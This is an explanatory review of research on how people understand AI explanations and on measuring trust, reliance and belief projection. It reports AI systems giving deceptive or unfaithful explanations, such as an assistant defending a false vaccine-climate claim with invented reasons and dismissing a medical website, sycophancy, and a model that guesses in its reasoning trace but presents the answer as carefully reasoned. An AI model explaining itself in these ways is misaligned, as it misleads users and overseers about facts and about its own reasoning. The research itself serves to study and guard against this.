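# How people understand AI explanations, and whether explanations can deceive them

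## What AI explanations are, and what it means for one to deceive

An AI explanation is whatever a system presents alongside its output to account for that output, such as a highlighted patch of an image or a paragraph of reasons. The recipient (some papers write "explainee") usually has to decide whether to accept the output. Suppose someone reads on social media that "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis". The story is new and a search doesn't settle it, so she asks an AI assistant. The assistant supports the claim and says that vaccine makers use lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating substances), which give off carbon monoxide that makes warming worse. She then looks at a reputable medical website, but the assistant's next reply dismisses the site as too limited and appeals to the latest scientific consensus.

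The scenario comes from *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), which points out that vaccine production does involve both processes, but that no evidence ties them to significant emissions. So the answer is wrong, but part of the reason given for it is true, and both are fluently written. The reader does not know whether the reason holds. She also does not know whether it had anything to do with how the model arrived at its answer, which is a separate question.

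### The forms an explanation takes

A written reason of this kind is only one of the forms in use.

- A saliency map is an image overlay marking the regions that supposedly had most influence on the output. For a photograph of a Bugatti convertible, the map in *Introspective Learning* (2022) picks out the bonnet.
- A feature list ranks the inputs by their weight in the decision. In the example of *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), a credit system refuses a loan and the list shows how far debt and income drove the refusal.
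- A similar example is an earlier case that resembles the present one: a system that classifies photographs of skin lesions might show a past photograph with the same diagnosis.
- A counterfactual names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, take a film review that a model rates as negative, "The movie was boring but visually ok"; with "great" in place of "boring", the rating would have been positive.
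- A written justification is text produced to say why an answer is right, often after the answer exists. The carbon monoxide story is one.
- A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its final answer: John has 5 apples, he gives 2 to Jane, 5 − 2 = 3.
- A summary of the trace is a shorter text that some products display in its place, for instance "subtracted the apples John gave away".

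Saliency maps and feature lists come from calculations on the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main methods for text, which give each word or word-piece in the input a score. One method deletes or masks a word and records how much the output changes. Another takes the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the word. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to this one, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the scores. Shapley values, which come from game theory, combine the differences a word makes when it is added to various subsets of the other words. These methods measure different things, so their scores may differ. Scores for single words also cannot show that two words mattered together, as when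 a name in a claim matches the same name in the evidence.

Written justifications and reasoning traces have another origin. The language model generates them as text, in the same way that it generates the answer.

### Explaining the process and arguing for the answer

Asking an AI system "why?" can mean two things. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) phrase them as "why did this behavior manifest?" and "why is this behavior correct?" An answer to the first describes a process inside the system, while an answer to the second is an argument about the world. That argument can be sound even if the model reached its answer by a lucky guess, and a true account of the process may describe a process that went wrong.

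With older systems, people had less occasion to confuse a description of the world with an explanation of how the AI reached its answer. Programmers wrote the rules of 1970s and 1980s expert systems by hand, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes some of the explanations as "fairly direct restatements" of those rules. In a medical system, the rule that produced a diagnosis was also the reason a doctor might give for it. With later systems, the same review warns, the line between describing things in the world and explaining how the AI classified them is blurry. Some designers kept the two visibly separate. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) presents a system that answers questions about images, writes a justification, and displays one attention map for the answer and another for the justification, so a viewer can see whether both drew on the same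 part of the image.

A language model delivers everything in one stream of prose, and the order of generation matters more than the reader can tell. Write x for the question, y for the answer and z for the explanation. Sun distinguishes three arrangements:

- The model answers first and explains afterwards. It draws y from p(y | x), the probabilities of the possible answers given the question, and then z from p(z | x, y).
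- The model explains first. It draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z).
- The model learns to produce both together, from p(z, y | x).

An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. It might still describe the process correctly, but once the answer is in the text, the natural continuation is an explanation that supports it. An explanation that comes first, such as a reasoning trace, could have shaped the answer, but the answer may still depend on other factors.

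The two kinds of text can also appear in one response and disagree. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) instructs a judge to look for cases where the model guesses in its trace, then presents the answer in its reply as though it had reached it by careful reasoning. A reader who sees only the reply does not see the guess.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that "why did you say that?" usually asks for "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense", and that people have no better access to the mechanism of their own brains than a language model, in justifying its answer, has to the computation behind it. On this view the blur is not a fault, because a model that gives good reasons has explained itself, provided that its training was consistent with the subject matter. This is partly right, since the reader of the vaccine headline could check the carbon monoxide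 claim with a chemist without knowing anything about the model. But the argument depends mostly on the condition about training, which is most doubtful when the answer is wrong, and that is when the recipient needs help. Some questions are also only about the model. An auditor who suspects that a lending model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race learns nothing from a good argument that the applicant was a poor risk.

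### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to a recipient. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to keep the two properties strictly separate, because many papers had conflated them. Definitions of plausibility still vary somewhat. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as the power to convince, whether or not the model is correct or the explanation is faithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) instead ties it to how well an explanation fits the user's understanding of how the model works. Defining plausibility as the power to convince is more useful for studying deception, since an explanation can persuade someone who has no understanding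 of the model.

Agarwal and colleagues imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. Its written explanation cites the white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction depends on the number of days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and a physician who finds it medically sensible has no obvious reason to look further.

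Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with a student who asks for the value of 5!. A faithful explanation might be that the model recalled the number from memory, which doesn't help someone who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. But that explanation seems more unhelpful than unconvincing, since many people know 5! by heart. The epilepsy model is a better example. If its explanation had named the weekday, it would have been faithful, but no physician would have found it convincing. A physician would have been right to reject the prediction, so the implausible explanation would have protected the patient.

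Reading an explanation closely will not show whether it is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because the nicer-looking highlights go with the right answers, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

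Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the model's input. Sun describes two tests for highlighted words. To test comprehensiveness, the experimenter removes the highlighted words and checks whether the model's confidence in its prediction falls. To test sufficiency, the experimenter keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. For written explanations, the experimenter can insert a word that changes the answer and see whether the new explanation mentions it. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model must choose whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible or implausible. With the options in one order, the model picks "plausible" and writes that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could certainly take one. With the options swapped, it picks "implausible" and writes that goalkeepers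 or defenders typically take throws and midfielders do not. Neither explanation mentions the order of the options, and a recipient would see only one of the two explanations.

All such tests are proxies, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. Sun notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Removing words, for example, may leave an input unlike anything the model normally handles. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation loses information because it simplifies, so any method will misrepresent the model on some inputs. They recommend that researchers ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and tasks, rather than search for one that is always faithful.

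### Four combinations, and the false beliefs they allow

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether the answer is right or wrong. The table illustrates the four combinations with the physician and the epilepsy model.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | She may conclude that the model is right whenever it cites the same factors. If the true basis looks absurd, she may reject a correct prediction. | She is right about the patient and wrong about the model: she thinks it weighs blood chemistry, and trusts it with the next patient on that ground. |
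| Wrong answer | She is right about the model and wrong about the patient: the model did weigh the blood count, and a sensible basis persuades her to accept a false prediction. | She is wrong about both, and the invented basis hides the weekday, the one clue that might have warned her. |

A faithful explanation can therefore still leave people with a false belief about the world. When a model uses a respectable method that happens to fail, an accurate report of that method can be very persuasive. The upper right cell is the easiest to overlook, because the prediction is correct and nobody has a reason to ask how the model made it. Jacovi and Goldberg have a similar worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

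Each cell lists what a recipient can come to believe. Whether she believes it depends on plausibility, which the table leaves out. The vaccine case also shows that some texts fit the columns badly. The story about carbon monoxide is an argument about vaccine production. Strictly, it is not a claim about the model, so it can misreport the model only if the reader takes it as the model's actual grounds for its answer. The assistant's later appeal to scientific consensus, however, is a false statement about what the answer is based on.

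### Misleading and deceptive

A misleading explanation leads recipients to a false belief about the world or the model, whatever anyone intended. A deceptive explanation is a misleading one that somebody produced or selected in order to mislead. The definition includes selection because language models make text so easy to produce. A person who generates twenty reasons for a false claim and posts the most convincing one has deceived her readers, even if the model wrote all twenty without any aim.

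Danry and colleagues instead call an explanation deceptive if it offers reasons to believe that something false is true, or that something true is false. Their definition depends on the explanation's conclusion and doesn't require the system to intend anything. The causes they list include hallucination (a model's invention of false content), weak reasoning, and sycophancy (a tendency to match the user's beliefs, which human feedback during training may encourage), none of which involves a plan to mislead. They also list deliberate exploitation. A deceptive explanation in their sense may be logically valid, so that it directly supports its conclusion, or it may only appear to support it.

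The explanations used to test people's beliefs in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) are deceptive under both definitions. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 complete the words "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines. In one headline, Planned Parenthood announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and GPT-3's completion described a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign with a different name. Whether or not GPT-3 intended anything, the researchers wanted an argument for a falsehood and kept the candidates that ranked best. If an ordinary assistant had produced the same sentence because it had the facts wrong, the explanation would still be deceptive by Danry and colleagues' definition, but only misleading by the stricter one.

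A researcher can apply their definition by checking the claim, without first settling whether a language model can intend anything. But the definition covers only arguments for false conclusions. The epilepsy model's explanation about blood counts would not qualify, because the prediction was correct, even though the explanation gives the physician a false belief about the model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* uses "deceive" for exactly this case, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation persuades a user that the model follows a rationale it does not follow. Evidence that explanations can deceive people about the news therefore does not show that they can deceive people about models, or the reverse.

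### Why the recipient needs studying

The text or image of an explanation does not determine which belief it will produce. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanations come about, separates giving an account from the recipient's reading of it, and treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question. In the earlier example of the refused loan, suppose debt is at the top of the feature list. A developer may read the list as a fact about the scoring model, while the applicant may read it as advice to pay off some debt and apply again. But the list does not show that a smaller debt would have changed the decision, which would require a counterfactual. Jacovi and colleagues argue that recipients fill such gaps with their own assumptions. An explanation can therefore be entirely accurate and still leave the applicant with a false belief about what the bank's model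 will do next time.

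## How researchers measure understanding, trust and reliance

To find out whether the refused loan applicant has understood a feature list, researchers have to get her to do or say something that depends on what she now believes. They might ask her to predict the system's decision about the next applicant, judge whether her own refusal was a mistake, or rate how much she trusts the system. The results may not agree. The list may make her trust the system more but spot fewer of its errors, and researchers who measured only her trust would conclude that the explanation had worked.

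*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone might distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, 2023).

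### Predicting the model's output

The most direct test of whether people understand a model is forward simulation, in which researchers show them a new input and ask them to predict the model's output. If people have learned how the model works from explanations, they should predict better than people who saw the same outputs without explanations. When the explanation is a reasoning trace, researchers can also ask which sentence, if deleted, would have changed the answer.

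Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, gave this test to 200 people. Their program labels restaurant comments as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Participants saw 20 comments with the program's labels, ten of which were wrong, and then predicted its labels for new comments. The program mishandles contractions, so it labels "Wasn't good..." as positive, and anyone who goes by the comment's meaning will wrongly predict "negative". If the program had nearly always been right, participants could have scored well by judging the comments themselves, without learning anything about the program.

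People can score well on forward simulation without understanding how the program works. Someone may notice that it gets "wasn't" wrong but never realise that it adds up word scores. Forward simulation also doesn't show what people will do with an answer when they need one. A physician might predict perfectly that the epilepsy model will output "high risk" without knowing whether the patient is at high risk.

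### Judging whether an answer is correct

For that, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. Let R be the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, and suppose the recipient accepts a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones. Then:

- accuracy = (a + W − b) / (R + W)
- rate of accepting wrong answers = b / W
- false trust = b / (a + b)

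Accuracy here means the accuracy of the recipient's judgements, not the AI's. Researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong answers that the recipient accepts, and false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, adds two more measures. It assumes that every answer gives the recipient some impression of being correct, that right answers give a stronger impression on average, and that she accepts whatever exceeds her threshold. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.84. Then:

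- sensitivity d′ = z(a/R) − z(b/W)
- response bias c = −½ [z(a/R) + z(b/W)]

Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression a person forms of right answers and the average impression they form of wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias describes where the person sets their threshold for accepting an answer, and a negative value means they lean towards accepting.

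An invented example shows why the choice among these measures matters. An AI gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. Without an explanation, people accept 30 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 40 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
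| Wrong answers accepted | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| False trust | 25 of 55 (45%) | 35 of 75 (47%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Response bias c | −0.13 | −0.68 |

With the explanation, people accept 70% of the wrong answers instead of 50%, but this change doesn't show up in accuracy. False trust barely changes either, because people accept more answers of both kinds, so its numerator and denominator grow together. The signal detection measures do show the change. The threshold is much lower, meaning the explanation made people more willing to accept answers, but sensitivity hardly differs, meaning it didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With so few answers, chance could easily produce the 0.06 gap in sensitivity.

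*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found in an experiment that explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper cautions against concluding from this that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain.

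Studies do not report these measures consistently. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 experiments report accuracy and 13 report overreliance, and overreliance is not always calculated the same way. The formula in their appendix divides the number of cases in which a person changed a correct first answer to an incorrect one by the number of all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, including those where the AI was right. A figure calculated this way is not comparable with the 70% in the table.

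### Answering before and after the advice

Someone who accepts an AI's wrong answer may have believed it already. To find out whether the AI's advice changed a person's answer, many researchers ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes, this procedure comes from research on human advice, where researchers call the person receiving advice the judge and the person giving it the advisor.

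When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

- weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Suppose the woman who read the vaccine headline gives it a 20% chance of being true. The assistant asserts it outright, which counts as 100%, and she moves to 60%. She has moved 40 of a possible 80 points, a weight of 0.5. This weight measures how much the assistant influenced her, but not whether the influence was good. To find that out, researchers have to compare true headlines with false ones. If explanations raise belief by the same amount for both, they have persuaded people without informing them. It also helps to have a group rate each headline twice with no explanation in between, because people may change a rating simply when asked again.

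For yes-or-no answers, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two fractions. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Neither fraction accounts for whether the answers are correct, so a high switch fraction could come from people who learn from good advice or from people who give in to bad advice.

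Schemmer and colleagues divide the disagreements according to who was right:

- relative AI reliance = (cases in which a person starts wrong, gets right advice and switches to it) / (all cases in which a person starts wrong and gets right advice)
- relative self-reliance = (cases in which a person starts right, gets wrong advice and keeps her answer) / (all cases in which a person starts right and gets wrong advice)

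Someone who took all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues therefore report the two scores separately. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports an online experiment with 126 people in which explanations shown with confidence scores helped people resist wrong advice but also made them less likely to take right advice. A single average could have hidden both changes.

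Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words LIME scored as most influential. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them (p = 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, which was not a significant difference.

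The authors take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That is doubtful, because without highlights people switched to right advice in 29.6% of the possible cases and to wrong advice in 28.1% (the remainder after 71.9%). They were about as ready to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, and anyone who keeps most first answers regardless of the advice will score high on self-reliance. With highlights the figures were 38.9% and about 31%, so the gap widened from 1.5 points to about 8. This could mean that people really did get better at telling right advice from wrong. But each person judged only 16 reviews, which leaves about four cases per person in each ratio, and the lack of a significant fall in self-reliance does not show that it stayed the same.

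Both ratios also exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree at the start. This makes sense for measuring whether people defer to the AI or keep their own answer, but it is a serious omission in the study of deception. If a reader already suspects that vaccines harm the climate and the assistant supplies a chemical reason, she answers "true" both before and after, and neither ratio counts her. The explanation may still have turned her suspicion into a conviction, a change that rating belief on a scale can detect.

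### Questionnaires

Asking people whether they trust a system is easy, and it is the only way to learn about the attitude itself. Schemmer and colleagues' questionnaire used typical statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI." Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, although the highlights appear to have changed what people did when their initial answer was wrong.

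Self-reports are some guide to behaviour. Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Reported reliance correlated more weakly, at 0.26, with how often people used the AI's explanations in their decisions. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, perhaps because they felt less need to rely on the system.

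Many questionnaires consist of statements that researchers wrote for a single study without checking that they measure what they were meant to measure. Schuff and colleagues more carefully developed a scale for perceived predictability, the degree to which people feel able to predict a system. They began with 60 candidate statements and cut them to six after expert ratings, written interviews with 25 crowd workers, and a trial with 200 people. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. Two statements are about having seen enough of the system ("I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves"), two are about whether its decisions follow a pattern and have discernible reasons, and two are about feeling able to predict it overall. Answers to the three pairs correlated at about 0.9, so a single score is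 enough for most purposes.

The trial used a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, and scores varied strongly with how predictable the researchers had made it. With the restaurant comments, however, people who saw word importance as a heatmap felt better able to predict the program than people who saw the same numbers as a bar chart, but they did not predict it any better. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions got worse, but they felt no less able to predict the program. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between how well people felt they could predict the program and how well they did was 0.05, practically zero.

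Schuff and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for trust, time spent and other factors. In that model, higher perceived predictability went with somewhat better predictions, while higher trust went with worse ones. Since the plain correlation between perceived predictability and prediction is so close to zero, the positive result depends on the adjustments and does not justify replacing a prediction test with the questionnaire. The researchers suspect that people fell back on their own reading of the comments, which they could not do with coloured shapes, and that this felt like understanding the program. A scale that records this feeling is useful because someone who wrongly feels able to predict a system has little motive to check it.

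### When ratings and artificial tasks point the wrong way

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), is the best-known warning about these methods. A proxy task is an artificial exercise, such as forward simulation, that stands in for the decision people would actually make with the system. Buçinca and colleagues ran a proxy task and a real decision task with the same photographs of food and the same simulated AI, which predicted whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

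In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They predicted equally well whether the AI showed similar plates or listed ingredients (64% correct), but trusted it more when it showed similar plates (3.55 versus 3.40 on a five-point scale). In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content for themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations. Those 65 instead trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 versus 3.44).

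People preferred the ingredient lists, but similar plates helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI's recommendation was incorrect, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists. When the recommendation was correct, the figures were 78% and 81%, too close to distinguish. Because three quarters of the recommendations were correct, overall accuracy was nearly the same, at roughly 74% and 73%. Neither the trust ratings nor overall accuracy would have led a designer to choose similar plates.

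Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. They argue that predicting the AI's decision requires studying the explanation, whereas a person judging a plate of food may glance at the recommendation and move on. This fits the results, but the two tasks differed in other ways. For example, only the proxy participants knew the true fat content. The differences in trust were also modest, though the team obtained the same main results when it repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up. The study shows that a proxy task or a rating can mislead, but it tested only one pair of explanations about food, so it cannot show how often this happens.

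### Thinking aloud, interviews and signs of attention

Accept-or-reject data do not show why people decided as they did. To find out, researchers can ask them to think aloud, saying what is on their minds as they work. When Buçinca and colleagues did this with 11 people, mostly graduate students, some decided about a plate of food first and then used the explanation's similar photographs as confirmation. When the explanation listed ingredients, participants tended to weigh them before deciding.

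But talking also seems to have changed what they did. Eight of the 11 preferred similar plates, as people in the proxy task had, even though these participants had the real decision task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to comment on the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. This is a conjecture based on 11 people from a different population, but it is a good reason not to treat spoken commentary as a record of ordinary use.

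Interviews after the task avoid the interference, but they rely on memory, and people may construct a tidy account of a decision they made in two seconds. Mueller and colleagues recommend combining interviews with prediction tasks when the aim is to learn how people picture the system. Researchers can then check people's accounts against their predictions. If a participant confidently explains how the restaurant program works but mispredicts half its labels, her account is wrong even if she sincerely believes it.

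Response times and eye tracking require no self-report. Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. These records can show that someone never looked at a saliency map, and so cannot have been influenced by its content, but not that someone who did look understood it. Long response times are also ambiguous, since careful checking and confusion both take time. In Schuff and colleagues' study, people who took longer over their predictions did somewhat better. Records of use can be just as informative. About a fifth of the participants who could test the program on their own sentences never did, and counting them as if they had would have led researchers to underestimate what testing can do.

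### Design choices that decide results

Much depends on whether people can check the AI's answer themselves. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' examples, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that anyone who knows churros can see by comparing the photographs. The reader of the vaccine headline can't check the carbon monoxide story this way. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, so the results may not generalize well to a physician who can examine the patient.

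The AI's error rate affects almost every summary figure. Suppose the people in the invented example still accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones without an explanation, and 80% and 70% with one, but 90 of the 100 answers are now right. Their accuracy rises from 59% without the explanation to 75% with it, which makes the explanation look very successful even though they still accept 70% of the wrong answers. False trust, which was over 45% with the original mix of answers, is now about 9%. Sensitivity and the rate of accepting wrong answers don't change, because neither depends on how many answers are right, though in practice people who meet fewer errors may also become less watchful.

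Experimenters often include extra AI errors so that they have enough to study. The hotel review AI was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half its advice was wrong, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Somebody who followed every recommendation would have scored 50% in the experiment and about 86% in normal use. Unaided participants scored around 55%, so sticking with one's own answer was reasonable in the experiment, though it would be a bad policy in normal use.

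How a study pays participants affects how much effort they put into each decision. Schemmer and colleagues added 12 cents for each correct decision to a base payment of 5.83 euros, while Buçinca and colleagues paid a flat sum. Participants paid a flat sum lose no money by accepting the AI's answer unread. A bonus gives them a reason to check it, although losing 12 cents is much less serious than making a wrong diagnosis.

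The comparison group determines which effects researchers can attribute to the explanation. In the food study, people were right 46% of the time without any AI, 68% with recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. If Buçinca and colleagues had compared only the first and last groups, they might have credited explanations with the full 28-point gain, although 22 points came from the recommendations. Comparing people with and without explanations still doesn't show whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. Researchers can test this with a placebic control, a sentence worded like a reason that carries no information, such as "the system classified this review as fake because of its characteristics". If people in the invented example also accepted 40 right and 35 wrong answers with that sentence, the content of the real explanation would not have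 affected how many answers they accepted.

Researchers must also decide whether each person sees one condition or several. In a between-subjects design, different people see different explanations, so habits formed with one explanation can't carry over to another, but the groups have to be large enough to even out differences between people. Schuff and colleagues had 25 people in each condition, which is few for detecting small effects. A within-subjects design needs fewer people because it compares each person's responses across conditions, but an obvious mistake by the AI under the first explanation may make people suspicious of the second. Buçinca and colleagues varied which explanation came first and, in the proxy task, placed the AI's six errors at the same positions for everyone, with three in each half of the session.

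## How people infer a model's behaviour from an explanation

In the food study, people who saw similar plates predicted 64% of the AI's decisions correctly, but that score doesn't show how they got from the photographs to a prediction. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes an account of how people get from a saliency map to a prediction. The account is written as an equation, so the researchers could compare it with people's answers for each image.

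One theory is that people who have no explanation expect the AI to decide as they would. According to the theory, people who see a saliency map compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and lean towards predicting the answer whose map matches best.

### Expecting the AI to agree

Yang and colleagues showed 41 people photographs with two labels, the true one and a wrong one, and asked which label ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had chosen. People picked the true label in 73% of trials, although ResNet-50 had misclassified two thirds of the photographs.

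The earlier paper *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) found the same tendency, which it calls belief projection. Without explanations, people predicted the AI's answer correctly 85% of the time when the AI was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. Somebody who recognised every object and assumed that the AI did too would score 100% and 0%. Projection was stronger when the two categories were more familiar, with people predicting the AI's right answers better and its mistakes worse. With saliency maps and well-chosen example images, people predicted 44% of the mistakes, up from 33%, but 79% of the right answers, down from 85%.

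These results could also occur because people think image classifiers are accurate. People nearly always identify everyday objects in photographs correctly, so they would make the same prediction whether they expect the classifier to agree with them or to be accurate. To separate these two expectations, researchers need questions with no right answer.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, used such questions. Participants made choices about risk, about sooner or later payments, about sharing money, and in strategic games. They then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. People who had chosen differently themselves also predicted different choices by the AI, even though they were all predicting the same average. He and colleagues describe the predictions with this model:

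predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (actual AI choice − average human choice)

Here ρ is how much people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r is the share of the AI's real departure from human behaviour that they anticipate. An unbiased person would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. The data ruled out both values. People projected their own preferences onto the AI and expected it to choose more like an average human than it did. They projected onto the AI about as much as onto other people, and those with more experience of generative AI did not predict its choices more accurately.

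So belief projection is probably real, and not just a result of people's high opinion of AI. But He and colleagues did not show participants any explanations. Their experiment supports the claim that people project their own answers onto an AI. It does not establish whether people also project their own reasons, which the rest of Yang and colleagues' theory requires.

### Comparing the map with one's own

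Write x for the image, c for a possible answer (a class, such as "toaster"), and e for the saliency map, which assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The theory gives P(c | e, x), the probability that a person who has seen the image and the map assigns to the AI having answered c:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The prior, p(c | x), is the probability the person gave to answer c before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is the probability that the person would have produced this map to justify c. The denominator sums over all the available answers c′ so that the revised probabilities add up to 1.

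The likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map is to the person's own:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ (1 − sim(e, eᴾ))]

In this formula eᴾ is the map that people would draw for answer c, sim is the similarity of the two maps, and λ is a positive number that sets how fast the likelihood decays as the maps become less similar. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's readiness to generalise from one stimulus to another falls off in roughly this way. For sim, Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity:

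sim(e, eᴾ) = Σ eᵢ eᵢᴾ / [√(Σ eᵢ²) × √(Σ (eᵢᴾ)²)]

Here eᵢ is the value of pixel i in the AI's map, and eᵢᴾ is its value in the drawn map. The result is 1 if both maps have the same pattern of emphasis and 0 if no pixel is highlighted in both.

In one trial the possible answers were "toaster" and "quill". The AI had answered "quill", but people who saw no map leaned towards "toaster". With invented numbers, suppose that the prior is 0.7 for toaster and 0.3 for quill, that the AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the toaster drawing and 0.8 to the quill drawing, and that λ = 4. Then:

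- likelihood for toaster = 4 × exp(−4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.163, which times the prior of 0.7 gives 0.114
- likelihood for quill = 4 × exp(−4 × 0.2) ≈ 1.797, which times the prior of 0.3 gives 0.539
- revised probability of quill = 0.539 / (0.539 + 0.114) ≈ 0.83

The map raises the person's belief that the AI will say quill from 30% to 83%. Its effect depends only on the gap between the two similarities, because it multiplies the odds of quill by exp(λ × gap), here exp(4 × 0.6) ≈ 11. A person with a prior of 0.7 for toaster reaches even odds at a gap of about 0.21, while someone with a prior of 0.95 needs a gap of about 0.74. People who feel sure what the AI will say therefore need a much more one-sided map to change their minds.

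The formula also implies that a map equally similar to both drawings has no effect, even if it resembles neither. If the AI's map highlights an empty corner that neither drawing includes, the formula predicts that people will ignore it, though many would surely take it as a sign that the AI had gone wrong. The 2021 paper suggests that maps help people spot errors partly by exposing highlights that make no sense. The formula can represent this only if people's drawings for the wrong answer happen to cover the senseless region.

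### The test with 89 photographs

The classifier had labelled 30 of the 89 photographs correctly and 59 incorrectly. To make a saliency map, the researchers covered the photograph with each of 1,000 random masks in turn and recorded the probability the classifier assigned to the answer. They then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left this probability high. Regions that tended to be visible when the probability was high came out bright.

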